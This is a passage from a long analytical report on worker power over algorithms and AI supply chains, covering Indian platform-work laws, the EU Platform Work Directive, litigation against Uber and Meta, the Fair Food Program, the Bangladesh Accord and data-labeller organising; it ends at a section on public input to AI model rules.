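The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, gives money voluntarily. In December 2025 it announced grants of $40.5 million to 208 American non-profits, an average of about $195,000 each. The recipients may spend the money as they see fit, so a community group could hire an organiser or a technical adviser more easily than an Indian welfare board could. But the foundation's directors, most of whom also sat on the company's board at the time, decide whether to make further grants and who gets them. Recipients have no vote, and a group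 that campaigns against an OpenAI product has to consider whether it will lose its next grant as a result.

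## Platform-work laws and the power to change an algorithm

A welfare fund can pay a rider's hospital bill, but it doesn't limit how her company sets her pay. Some of the new platform-work laws cover algorithmic management as well as welfare. A worker could gain three powers over an automated system: to know how it works, to contest its decisions about her, and to change its rules for everyone.

A delivery app might block a rider's account because her selfie did not match the photo on file. The power to know would let her find out that the photo check caused the block and how close a match the app demands. The power to contest the decision may get her account back. Neither power helps the next rider whom the check wrongly rejects. To help that rider, someone has to loosen the check or have a person look at each failed photo. A company that loses enough individual cases may do this, but it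 can also restore one account at a time and leave the check unchanged.

India's first law of this kind, the *Rajasthan Platform Based Gig Workers (Registration And Welfare) Act, 2023*, has no provision on automated systems, although it gives workers the right to "participate in all decisions taken for their welfare" through the board it sets up. Bihar passed its own law in 2025, according to PRS Legislative Research's *State Legislative Brief*. *The Karnataka Platform Based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Act, 2025* and the *Telangana Platform Based Gig Workers (Registration, Social Security and Welfare) Act, 2026* both mention automated systems.

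### Seats and votes on the boards

Each of the three laws creates a board with seats for workers, platforms and the state. Karnataka and Telangana also let a technical expert attend, but only as an invited guest. The table shows the number of voting members that each Act lists.

| State | Workers | Platforms | Civil society and others | Ministers and officials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
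| Karnataka | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Telangana | 4 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 19 |

Worker representatives hold about a quarter of the votes in Karnataka and a fifth in Telangana, compared with six of 14 on the Pune board. The state government nominates all of them, so riders do not elect their representatives.

If everyone attends, Rajasthan's six officials can pass any motion on their own, because the minister in the chair breaks ties. Telangana's nine officials need one more vote, and Karnataka's five need three. In Karnataka, workers and platforms together hold eight of the 15 votes and could outvote the state if they voted together. Workers in Telangana and Karnataka can't pass or block a motion without other members' votes.

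Telangana's Act sets the quorum at a third of the members, so the nine officials could hold a valid meeting alone. Karnataka's Rules, the detailed regulations under its Act, are stricter. The South First's *Karnataka Platform-Based Gig Workers Act, 2025 rules notified* (2026) reports that a meeting needs half of the officials, half of the platforms' members and half of the workers' members. Three of the four members from either the workers or the platforms could therefore stop a meeting by staying away, but not for long, since a member who misses more than three meetings in a row without permission loses the seat. The chair can also circulate a resolution instead of holding a meeting.

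More board seats alone would not give workers control over an algorithm, because the boards have little authority over algorithms. Under Karnataka's Act, the board registers workers and companies, checks that companies pay the welfare fee, runs and reviews benefit schemes, consults workers' associations and asks companies for aggregated data on the work done. Telangana's board has similar functions. Neither board can approve, reject or amend a pay formula, a rating system or a method of assigning orders. But Telangana's government can give its board further functions by publishing a notification, so it could have the board supervise algorithms without a new Act.

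### Asking how the system works

Section 13 of Karnataka's Act requires a company to tell workers, in simple language, "the procedure to seek information" about the automated systems that affect their fares, earnings and ratings. The company does not have to publish the answers. Section 12 of Telangana's Act has almost the same wording. A rider who wants to know why her pay fell must first learn that she can ask and then work out what to ask about.

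Karnataka's Rules add a deadline of five working days for companies to reply to questions about fares, earnings, ratings and automated decisions, according to Legality Simplified's *Karnataka Issues Final Rules for Platform-Based Gig Workers, 2025*. This is better than no reply, but the Act sets no standard for how complete a reply must be. A company could tell a rider that her pay depends on "distance, demand and other factors" without giving their weights, and she still could not check the calculation.

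The rider in Telangana has two advantages. Her contract must set out how her pay is calculated, including incentives and deductions. She can also complain to a dispute committee if the company fails to give her the information she asked for about its automated systems.

Jagrati Gupta takes a more favorable view in *Beyond the app*, describing the Telangana Act's safeguards on algorithmic transparency as strong. Rajasthan's law has no such safeguards, but Telangana's depend on individual workers making requests. The Act does not give unions or the board a right to inspect the system itself, and the answers one rider receives are little evidence of how the company treats 10,000 others.

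### Contesting a block or a deduction

Workers get more help with individual decisions. Both Acts treat blocking or suspending an account for any length of time as termination. If Raju Kumar, the New Delhi rider whose account Zomato closed for a week, had worked in Karnataka, the company would have owed him written reasons and 14 days' notice. In Telangana, it would have owed him reasons and seven days' notice. Companies may act at once in Karnataka if the case involves bodily harm, and in Telangana if it involves a threat to a customer.

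A Karnataka worker who objects to a block or a deduction first goes to a dispute committee inside the company. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2025) says that management and workers must have equal representation. The South First reports that the committee has a president, two administrative staff and at least three senior gig workers, so the two sides are equal only if the president counts as management. At least two members must be women. The worker has seven working days to complain, and the committee has 15 to decide.

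If she is unhappy with the result, she can appeal to the welfare board, whose decision is final. The workers' four votes on the board could matter to someone whom an algorithm has locked out of her job. But the board only has to meet once every three months, and Legality Simplified reports that it must decide appeals within 30 working days. It will have to meet much more often or decide appeals by circulating papers, which gives members less chance to question the company.

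A ruling also settles only the case before the board. If a company wrongly blocked one rider, the Act does not require it to review the accounts of other riders rejected by the same check. A union could make the check expensive to keep by bringing 500 similar complaints at once, but each rider would still need to come forward within the time limit.

Telangana's committees are compulsory only for companies with at least 100 registered gig workers. The Act leaves their membership to be set by rules and lists five kinds of dispute they can hear. A rider can complain that the company paid her less than the contract provides, gave no reason for a deduction or ended her work without notice, but the list does not cover a complaint that the formula in the contract is unfair. The Act also creates no appeal from the company's committee to the board.

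Rajasthan has the weakest rights over algorithms but the heaviest general fines, up to 500,000 rupees for a first breach and five million for later ones. Karnataka's maximum is 5,000 rupees (about $60) for a first breach and 100,000 after that. Telangana's Act sets fines for unpaid fees and for failing to submit required information, but none specifically for changing an automated system without notice.

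### Changing the rules for everyone

Telangana's Act comes closest to the third power. Section 13 requires a company to give workers at least 14 days' notice of a change to their contracts or of "any material change" in its automated systems. Karnataka requires this notice only for changes to contracts, so a company there could change how it assigns orders without notice if the contract stayed the same.

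Two weeks' notice would have helped Susan in Nairobi, who complained that companies "just change it". It gives drivers time to compare the old and new rates and organise a response. However, the Act does not define "material", so the company decides first whether a change is large enough to announce. The company also does not have to consult the workers or show the change to the board. A worker who dislikes the change may end her contract without losing entitlements she already has, but if she stays, the new system applies to her.

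Section 13 also lets the state government set standard rates of pay, for all platform work or for particular services, and prescribe how companies must calculate them. This could change the pay formula for every rider in the state. A standard rate might also cover work that companies do not pay for now, such as climbing the stairs to a customer's door. Anjali S. points out that delivery pay often depends on the kilometres travelled and leaves out these extra steps, much as merchants once expected porters to stack sacks without pay.

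Even then, a company could recover the money. Suppose it pays 35 rupees per delivery plus a bonus of 100 rupees for completing 20 in a day. If the government sets a minimum of 40 rupees per delivery, the company can comply and cancel the bonus. A rider who completes 20 deliveries gains 100 rupees from the higher rate and loses the 100-rupee bonus, so she still earns 800 rupees. Whether this is legal would depend on how the government treats incentives when it defines the standard rate. Limits on pay would also not change how the company assigns orders, and a rider with a good rate still earns little if she gets few orders.

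The government has the power to set rates but does not have to use it. Workers can lobby for a higher rate, but the Act does not give them a vote on it or require the government to consult the board. In Pune, by contrast, the porters' unions negotiate their rates with the merchants.

### A partial copy of the Mathadi boards

Anjali S. argues that the state laws copy the form of the Mathadi boards but leave out much of what made them useful to porters. She objects to the small levies and the lack of regular pay-setting. She also objects that the laws don't guarantee workers freedom of association, even though companies have blocked the accounts of people who formed unions or discussed collective action. Because a few large companies control the data, she expects them to dominate decisions even where workers have seats.

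Her paper assessed Telangana's 2025 Bill, and the Act that the state passed in 2026 addresses part of her criticism. The Act lets the government set standard rates, so it is no longer quite right to say that none of these laws regulates pay. But this power is optional and falls well short of regular negotiations, so her main point about pay still holds.

She is right about freedom of association. The Telangana Act does not give workers a right to form a union, forbid companies to punish them for joining one, or require companies to bargain. A company that blocks an organiser's account must give a valid reason in writing, which offers some protection, but it might not give the real reason. The omission is serious because the Mathadi boards worked best where porters already had a strong union. A rider appointed to a board by the government would have no organisation behind her unless she already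 belonged to one.

Anjali S. also criticises the laws for neglecting women, especially over sexual harassment, maternity and childcare. According to Legality Simplified, Karnataka's Rules require companies to handle harassment cases under India's 2013 sexual harassment law and allow the board to create maternity benefits. Telangana's Act reserves at least one seat for a woman among the representatives of workers, platforms and civil society, and gives the board the task of designing schemes for women, but it has no section on harassment.

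A Mathadi board is supposed to assign jobs and pass on the pay, so it holds the records itself, whereas under the gig laws the company does both and reports to the state. The gig-work boards receive payment data that would once have been very hard to collect, but the software that produces the payments remains entirely the company's.

### The platforms' case in Karnataka

In June 2026 several companies and an industry association asked the Karnataka High Court to strike down the state's law. Siddesh M S reports in *Swiggy, Zepto, others move Karnataka High Court challenging Gig Workers Welfare Act* that the companies included Swiggy, Zepto, Urban Company and Eternal, which owns Zomato. They mainly argue that India's Parliament already dealt with gig workers in the Code on Social Security of 2020, which provides for identifying gig workers, creating welfare schemes and collecting contributions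 from aggregators. The companies say Karnataka has built a parallel system that conflicts with the Code and costs them more.

Article 254 of India's constitution supports this kind of argument. Under it, a national law generally prevails over a conflicting state law on a subject that both governments may regulate, unless the president has approved the state law. Karnataka's Act records only the governor's assent, so the companies have a serious case, at least against the parts that deal with welfare.

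The claim about cost is weaker. Karnataka's Act counts the state fee towards what a company owes under the national Code, with a yearly adjustment for any difference. Uber, which filed its own petition in July, argues that the Rules go beyond the Act on this point. Even if the fund duplicates the Code, a conflict over automated systems is harder to see, because the Code's provisions on gig workers concern social security and do not require companies to explain their algorithms.

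Besides challenging the fee, the companies want the court to cancel the Rules, the creation of the board, and the 21 May notices directing them to set up dispute committees. The Siasat Daily's *IFAT, TGPWU oppose challenge to Karnataka Gig Workers Act* (2026) reports that three workers' organisations strongly condemned the challenge.

On 3 July Justice M. Nagaprasanna refused to suspend the Act. *Gig Workers Act*, by Siddesh M S, reports that the companies had to deposit the fee for the second quarter of the year with the court within three weeks, and that the state could take no coercive steps against them until the next hearing. The companies had offered a bank guarantee instead, arguing that a cash deposit would hurt their financial statements, but the judge rejected both the offer and the argument, saying that the state was not asking for the money "as a charity". *Uber moves Karnataka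 High Court challenging Gig Workers Act*, also by Siddesh M S, reports that on 28 July another judge gave Uber the same terms, with three weeks to pay, and set 24 August as the date for replies to its petition.

These orders protect the workers' money better than their power over algorithms. If the Act survives, the deposited fees can go to the fund. But while the orders last, the state apparently cannot punish a company that refuses to set up a dispute committee or answer a question about its system. Meanwhile, a rider who loses her account may have nowhere to take her complaint. A ruling against Karnataka would also encourage companies to challenge Telangana's Act, which rests on similar powers and also records only its governor's assent.

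### Telangana's uncertain start

Reports give different dates for the start of Telangana's law. In early August, The Siasat Daily's *Telangana set to roll out gig workers' welfare law from Aug 15* (2026) reported that the state had settled its guidelines under growing pressure from unions, which had called a strike. Open Magazine's *Rahul Gandhi in Hyderabad* says the Act came into force on 2 June but the state was still preparing to introduce the rules in mid-November. The launch was on 14 November. Both reports may be partly right, since the Act lets the government choose different dates for different provisions.

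The delay matters because much of the Act depends on rules for how workers ask about automated systems, who sits on the companies' dispute committees and how often the board meets. Until the state makes these rules, a worker may have a legal right but no set procedure for using it.

According to IANS, Rahul Gandhi said at the launch that the law would put workers' data on their phones, including their rides, deliveries, hours and earnings. This would be very useful, but the Act provides for less. It requires a real-time record of every payment and welfare fee, reasons for deductions, and a procedure for asking about automated systems. A record showing that a delivery earned a rider 38 rupees does not explain why she earned that amount.

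Few workers seem to have known about any of this before the launch. For *11 hours shifts, no job security*, Kunda (2026) interviewed gig workers in Hyderabad, including a man who packs orders at a Zepto store, and reported in September that most had never heard of the law. These were a journalist's interviews and not a survey, and November's publicity may have reached more people. But a right to information that works only on request is of little use to workers who don't know they have it.

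### The ILO convention and the EU directive

Convention 193, the ILO's treaty on platform work, requires companies to tell workers about their automated systems, whereas the Indian laws only require them to explain how to ask. It gives workers a right to have individual decisions reviewed, but leaves changes to the rules behind those decisions to collective bargaining. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries have ratified them. Since the ILO's conference adopted this one only in June 2026, drivers cannot yet rely on it in court.

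The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires companies to tell workers which kinds of decision their systems make, what data and main parameters the systems use, and how much weight each of those parameters carries. Companies must give workers a summary by their first working day and again before changes that affect their working conditions, and must give workers' representatives a fuller version. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a platform's system gives cancellations more weight than customer ratings, a courier in Lisbon should therefore learn this without having to guess what to ask.

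She would also have more protection against a wrong decision. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the company must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, the company must answer within two weeks. If the decision breached her rights, the company must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

Unlike Karnataka's Act, the directive also links individual errors to the rules that produced them. At least every two years, companies must evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers, with the participation of workers' representatives. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the company must prevent such decisions in future, where appropriate by modifying the system or switching it off. This duty would clearly apply to a photo check that keeps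 rejecting people with darker skin, but not to a pay formula that is low but legal.

Most other changes require consultation. A company must inform and consult employees' representatives before it introduces or substantially changes an automated system. The representatives may bring an expert, and a company with more than 250 platform workers in the country must pay for one if the cost is proportionate. This helps with workers' lack of technical expertise, which the Indian boards mostly don't address. Four riders with no engineer would struggle to question Zomato's data scientists. The two sides should try to reach agreement, but the company can go ahead without it.

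Under this provision, only the representatives of platform workers who are employees have a right to be consulted about a planned change. Self-employed couriers still get information, explanations and reviews. The directive partly addresses this gap by requiring countries to presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts indicate that the company controls them. But the company can rebut the presumption, and a courier may wait years for a court to decide her status.

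Employee status can bring much more than consultation. In Germany, an employer generally needs the works council's consent to use technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee with an equal number of members from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. This protection covers every employee in the workplace, but it depends on having an employer and an elected council, which most dispersed groups lack.

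The directive makes it easier for such groups to organise. It requires companies to provide a private way for platform workers to contact one another and for their representatives to reach them, and it bars companies from reading the messages. Neither the Karnataka nor the Telangana Act has an equivalent, so organisers there still have to find riders outside restaurants and in chat groups.

### What drivers have found out for themselves

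Drivers in Europe began using data-protection law for this purpose well before the directive. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, lets people demand a copy of their personal data. When a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and for a human to review the decision.

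Drivers took Uber to court in Amsterdam, where its European business is based, with help from the App Drivers & Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps workers obtain their data. Uber had accused some of the drivers of fraud and closed their accounts. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that in several cases this review was little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain the decisions. A lower court later made Uber pay €584,000 in penalties because it had not given two of the drivers enough information.

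The rulings showed that a company cannot avoid the law by having someone simply approve whatever the software recommends. But getting explanations for a handful of people took years of litigation and the help of a support organisation. The court did not redesign Uber's fraud detection, and a driver whose account was closed afterwards would have had to start the process again.

Even getting a copy of one's own data can be difficult. More than 170 French drivers complained about Uber to a human-rights group, which took the matter to the French privacy regulator. That regulator passed the case to its Dutch counterpart, which announced a €10 million fine in January 2024. The Dutch regulator found, among other things, that Uber had made requesting data needlessly complicated and placed the form deep inside the app.

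Drivers who combine their data can find patterns that none of them could see from their own trips alone. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford worked with Worker Info Exchange to analyse about 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers who had requested their records. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, which ended the fixed link between fares and drivers' pay, its typical share of the fare rose from about 25 to 29 per cent, and on some trips it took more than half. Most drivers earned less per hour. The drivers were volunteers and may differ from the rest, and Uber disputed the figures.

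Workers can also audit their pay without a legal right to data if they know how it used to be calculated. Shipt, an American grocery-delivery company, used to pay its shoppers $5 plus 7.5 per cent of the order. In 2020 it introduced a new algorithm and did not publish how it worked. Willy Solis, a shopper, began collecting pay receipts from colleagues. Dan Calacci, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then built a tool that shoppers could text screenshots to.

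A $100 order would have paid $12.50 under the old formula, so a shopper who received $11 had taken a 12 per cent pay cut. More than 200 shoppers took part, and about 40 per cent of them were earning less than before. The rest were earning the same or more, which explains why shoppers who compared notes in small groups could not agree whether Shipt was cutting pay.

Workers can learn from an audit like this what a formula does to their pay, but Shipt's managers still decided whether to keep the formula. Such audits are mainly useful as evidence for groups that can apply pressure, such as a union in negotiations or a government choosing a standard rate.

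Telangana and Karnataka could make these audits much easier, since their payment systems are supposed to record every payout to every worker. The South First reports, however, that Karnataka's Rules allow the use of workers' data only to analyse social security benefits. The board may therefore have the best evidence in the state on how companies pay their riders but no authority to use it to investigate a pay formula. Each registered worker will have a dashboard that shows her own payments, so riders could still pool these records, as Shipt's shoppers did with their receipts.

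## Agreements that bind the company at the top of a supply chain

Many of the people who label data or moderate content for AI companies work for contractors. The contractor's client sets the budget, chooses the material and usually writes the instructions for sorting it. If a labeller asks for higher pay or a clearer instruction, the contractor may have little power to agree. The client could grant both requests, but it doesn't employ the labeller.

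Pickers on American farms and garment workers in Bangladesh had the same difficulty as SEWA's cloth carriers, but the carriers could bargain with the merchants who paid them. The pickers and garment workers needed concessions from companies several steps up the supply chain, and their organisations got some of those companies to sign enforceable contracts.

### How Florida farmworkers reached the buyers

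The Coalition of Immokalee Workers began organising tomato pickers in Florida in the early 1990s. Its founders were immigrants from Mexico, Haiti and Guatemala. They uncovered several cases of forced labour and helped put more than a dozen labour contractors in prison, but new abusers took their place. According to the Fair Food Standards Council's *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025), the coalition decided that the underlying problem was the power of supermarkets and fast-food chains. These companies had grown large enough to keep pushing down the price of tomatoes, which held down pickers' wages.

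In 2001 the coalition started asking the chains to pay a penny more per pound and to favour growers who met a code of conduct. A picker's bucket holds at least 32 pounds, so the premium is at least 32 cents a bucket, and most of it goes to workers. ProPublica reports that this could raise their pay by more than 20 per cent.

The growers resisted, and their trade body, the Florida Tomato Growers Exchange, threatened to fine members $100,000 if they worked with the coalition. It dropped the threat after one farm left the exchange to win business from McDonald's and Taco Bell, which had promised to buy from farms willing to take part. In October 2010 Pacific Tomato Growers became the first to join the Fair Food Program, and most of Florida's tomato industry soon followed.

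Fourteen large buyers now have binding contracts with the coalition. Pickers on participating farms learn about their right to breaks in paid sessions led by current and former farmworkers. If a supervisor refuses to let them take breaks, they can call a hotline at any hour and speak to an investigator from the Fair Food Standards Council, which monitors the programme. The council investigates and agrees a correction with the grower. If the grower repeatedly fails to make it, the council can suspend the farm, and all 14 buyers must then stop buying from it until it passes a new audit.

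The council also inspects farms without waiting for complaints and interviews at least half of the workers present, which makes it less likely to miss abuses than on a short visit. According to the council, auditors sponsored by the food industry once announced in Immokalee that they had found no slave labour. Later that day, workers escaped from a truck in which a contractor had locked them, and some of them had worked on the farms the auditors had visited.

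ProPublica adds that growers in the programme must stop using outside labour contractors. "If you're using labor contractors, you have zero visibility," said Jon Esformes, the head of Pacific. The change was easier for Pacific than for a small farm because Pacific already had a personnel department.

### Results on the farms

By the 2023–24 season, workers had made 3,919 complaints to the hotline. The Fair Food Standards Council resolved 54 per cent within two weeks and 73 per cent within a month. It recovered $638,948 in wages through complaints, and buyers paid more than $50 million in premiums. The premiums average about $4 million a season over 13 seasons, or roughly $200 for each of the 20,000 workers the programme now covers. Protection from abuse is probably worth more to many of them than the bonus.

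Average compliance scores rise from 54 out of 100 among new growers to 95 among those that have stayed longest. Some of this rise may come from selection, because growers that dislike the rules are less likely to stay. The council has suspended no one since 2019 and argues that the threat of suspension is now enough. But it is judging its own programme, and a lack of suspensions could also mean that a monitor has become lenient. In 2021–22 the share of growers that dealt properly with injuries and illness fell from 94 to 59 per cent, partly because new farms had joined, but the council still suspended no one.

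ProPublica's independent reporting supports the main claim that conditions improved. It also found that the programme covers only about 50 of the country's nearly two million farms. Most buyers apply it to only a few crops, so a chain may buy its tomatoes under the code but not its lettuce. Susan Marquis, a professor at Princeton, blames the buyers for the low number of growers, since a farm has little reason to accept audits its customers don't require.

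Some large buyers refuse to join, saying that farms are responsible for how they treat their workers. Wendy's uses its own supplier code instead. The coalition has marched, written to shareholders and threatened boycotts, but it complained in *The human rights crisis in Kroger's supply chain* (Columbus Free Press, September 2026) that the supermarket chain Kroger still would not sign.

### The Bangladesh Accord

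In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. A corporate-sponsored auditor had certified a garment factory in the building shortly before it fell, according to the Fair Food Standards Council. Survivors said they had seen cracks but were afraid of losing their jobs if they reported them.

Within a month, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Bangladesh Accord, a safety agreement with fashion brands. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) describes the Accord as the first agreement that legally bound brands to make their contractors remove fire, electrical and structural hazards. It does not set wages, but it lets the unions take a brand to arbitration.

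The unions took brands to arbitration twice in 2016. In one case they argued that a brand had not made its factories fix hazards in time. According to IndustriALL, the brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or roughly $13,000 each, and gave $300,000 to a fund for supply-chain workers. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018) shows that both brands settled before the main hearing and that the tribunal kept their names secret. The unions won money for repairs but did not get a public ruling that could guide later cases. The dispute lasted about two years, and the unions had free lawyers, which a new association of data labellers might struggle to find.

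The agreement, now called the International Accord, has since expanded to Pakistan. It includes 300 brands and more than 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers. The parties renewed it in 2023 for three years, with an automatic extension for three more.

By June 2026, inspectors in Bangladesh had found 156,325 hazards in 1,773 factories and had confirmed the correction of 81 per cent, which left about 30,000 unconfirmed, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). For boiler hazards, inspectors had confirmed only 13 per cent of repairs, although factories said they had dealt with 73 per cent. Regular follow-up inspections of boilers began only in June 2025, so many repairs may be waiting for a check.

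### Moderators and labellers in Kenya

Content moderators have tried to hold the company at the top of the supply chain responsible through the courts. Sama, a San Francisco firm with a large office in Nairobi, used to do most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a former university science teacher who took a job at Sama and within weeks saw friends' faces in the material he reviewed.

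Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, lost his job at Sama after trying to organise his colleagues in 2019. He sued over working conditions in May 2022. In March 2023 another 43 moderators sued Meta, Facebook's owner, arguing that it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. About 140 more later joined them. In June 2023 a Nairobi judge took the provisional view that Meta was their principal employer, and in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed the cases against Meta to proceed. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) traces both cases.

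The moderators still had no final answer in November 2026. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human-rights organisation, was calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms. Thirty former moderators are also seeking 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama, or 120 million per moderator, according to *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni).

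The Nairobi office has helped people besides the moderators. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan institute are suing Meta, alleging that its algorithms spread hatred during the Tigray war. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) explains that the High Court accepted the case because Facebook's moderation centre was in Nairobi when the plaintiffs filed it. Gathimba also argues that Kenya's government has in effect taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs.

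Workers who win better terms from a contractor can quickly lose both those terms and their jobs if its client leaves. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, and said it had tried to persuade the client to stay (Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026)).

The moderators have organised as well as sued. In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form an African Content Moderators Union. In April 2025 UNI, one of the two federations behind the Accord, launched a global alliance of moderators' unions in the same city, with members from countries including Ghana, Turkey and the Philippines. The alliance wants limits on exposure to disturbing material, realistic quotas, living wages and mental-health care. Organising across countries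 makes sense because a union in Nairobi alone cannot stop a client from moving the work to Accra. But the alliance's demands will bind a technology company only if it signs an agreement.

### The companies' case

Meta says that Sama employed the moderators, and has argued that a company not registered in Kenya cannot be sued there. It also says that it requires its contractors to provide good pay and support. In 2025, the contractor GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 people who had been evaluating the answers of Google's AI systems, some of whom had been campaigning over pay. Google responded similarly, saying that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers and were responsible for working conditions, and that Google audited suppliers against its own code of conduct.

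This argument has some merit. The contractor recruits the workers, manages the office and keeps the personnel records, and a client with dozens of suppliers cannot supervise every shift. If courts treated every large customer as an employer, some customers would stop buying from places where they might be sued, and the workers there would lose their jobs.

But the client often controls what the workers most want to change. Sama cannot reduce the number of violent videos that Facebook's users post, and it can't easily pay more than its contract allows. The Fair Food Program avoids the argument over who the employer is. Taco Bell's agreement doesn't make it the pickers' employer, and the grower remains responsible for their wages and safety. Taco Bell only has to pay the premium and stop buying from growers that the council suspends. An AI company could accept similar duties without admitting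 that it employs Sama's workers.

### What a labelling agreement would need

Cost need not be a large obstacle to such agreements. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and abuse, while the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama said its price also had to cover offices, benefits, managers and quality checks. An extra $1 an hour, passed straight to the labellers, would have raised OpenAI's hourly cost by 8 per cent and the labellers' pay by at least half.

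Getting an AI developer to sign would be harder. Shoppers can recognise the Fair Food label on a tomato, but chatbot users never see the examples that labellers sorted to train the chatbot. Labelling work is also easier to move than a farm. An agreement would therefore have to cover all of a developer's contractors, in every country, and discourage the developer from leaving as soon as workers complained. The first Accord addressed this problem by committing brands to maintain their orders from their main Bangladeshi factories for two years, if doing so was commercially viable.

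The monitor would need access to the work. An auditor can walk through a tomato field, but home-based labellers work alone, often under confidentiality agreements. The developer would have to disclose its contractors' names to the monitor and let labellers show the monitor their instructions and pay records.

### Turkopticon and Dynamo

The Nairobi moderators shared an office, which made it easier for them to organise. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses and researchers post small online tasks, are much more dispersed. They work alone, often for many clients in a day, and a client can reject finished work without paying for it.

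In 2008 Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, a browser add-on that lets data labellers rate their clients on pay, fairness, communication and speed of payment. A labeller can skip a client's tasks if others have accused it of rejecting good work. The ratings give labellers some of the information that office workers get from colleagues. However, a client with bad ratings can carry on as before if enough people still need the money.

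Researchers and workers launched the site Dynamo in 2014 to help Mechanical Turk workers act together. Workers could propose campaigns anonymously, and an idea went ahead if it got 25 votes. One campaign produced guidelines for academics that recommended paying workers at least 10 cents a minute, or $6 an hour. In another, workers wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, to explain who they were and ask for better treatment. Amazon later closed the account Dynamo used to check that new members were Mechanical Turk workers, so the site could not admit any more.

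*The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) still cites both tools as examples of how researchers can support organising. Both relied on clients' goodwill or concern for their reputation. The ILO's Convention 193 could give workers something firmer to rely on, since it protects collective bargaining and, as Human Rights Watch points out, covers data labelling through platforms.

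### Better terms without a say over the model

A picker can report a dirty toilet or stop work when there is lightning, but she has no say in Taco Bell's recipes. An agreement on labelling could likewise double people's pay and leave the labelling specification unchanged. If a client tells labellers in Nairobi to mark as abusive a slang word that friends there use affectionately, they will have to do so however well they are paid, and the model will still learn to remove harmless jokes.

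Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang studied this lack of control at annotation companies in Argentina and Bulgaria. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), they found that labels mostly reflected the categories clients imposed, and that annotators had little room to use their own judgement.

In a 2020 legal settlement, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American content moderators, most of whom worked for contractors, and to introduce tools that muted videos and showed them in black and white by default. The tools made the work less distressing, but Facebook still decided which posts the moderators should remove.

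Refusing a project comes closer to influencing what a client builds. In early 2022 Sama began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI. After its staff in East Africa raised concerns that some categories were illegal, Sama ended the project and cancelled its other work for OpenAI. The workers' objections seem to have mattered, but managers made the decision. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication and that it had never wanted illegal images.

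Engineers have had more success. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, describes how Google's employees pressed the company in 2018 to withdraw from Project Maven, a US military project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract. Reis credits engineers' bargaining power to the shortage of people with their skills. The Intercept reported in 2019 that online gig workers had also labelled images for Google's work on Maven without knowing what the images were for, so they had little chance to object.

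An agreement could give labellers some of this power. A developer might promise to tell them the purpose of each project, let them refuse to work on it without losing their jobs, and answer objections to an instruction in writing within ten days. Similarly, farmworkers' health and safety committees already meet growers every month, though to discuss working conditions. A duty to answer objections would only require the developer to consult labellers. They would have a binding say if an independent arbitrator could order the developer to change an instruction, or if the developer could not use an instruction that the labellers' committee had rejected.

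Even then, labellers would not necessarily represent the people a model affects. They may notice that a category makes no sense long before an engineer does, but those paid per item have a reason to prefer simple categories they can apply quickly. A benefit claimant may need a more careful distinction between fraud and an honest mistake, so claimants would need their own representative when the developer defines those categories.

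## Public input to the rules that AI models follow

Labellers in Nairobi have little chance to question the categories that a client chose for them to apply. Some AI developers have begun to ask outsiders what rules their models should follow. They recruit a sample of the public, ask how a chatbot should behave, and use the answers to train a model or revise a written policy. A driver with no union can take part because the developer organises the process, but the developer also decides what to do with her answers.

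### Principles, rankings and tests

A developer can consult the public on the written principles that guide a model's training, the ranking of its answers, and the tests it must pass. To rank answers, people compare several answers to the same question, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind those people prefer.

Suppose a government chatbot advises benefit claimants, and one asks whether she must declare a gift from her sister. Claimants might agree on the principle that the chatbot should admit when it is unsure. They might rank a reply that refers her to an adviser above a confident guess. Or they might write down 200 questions that claimants really ask and decide how many wrong answers to allow.

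*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) favours written principles because the public can understand and debate them more easily than the opaque choices of the crowdworkers who usually rank answers. But principles leave much open to interpretation, and each ranking covers only one case. Tests show how the finished model behaves, but only on the questions someone thought to include.

### Collective Constitutional AI

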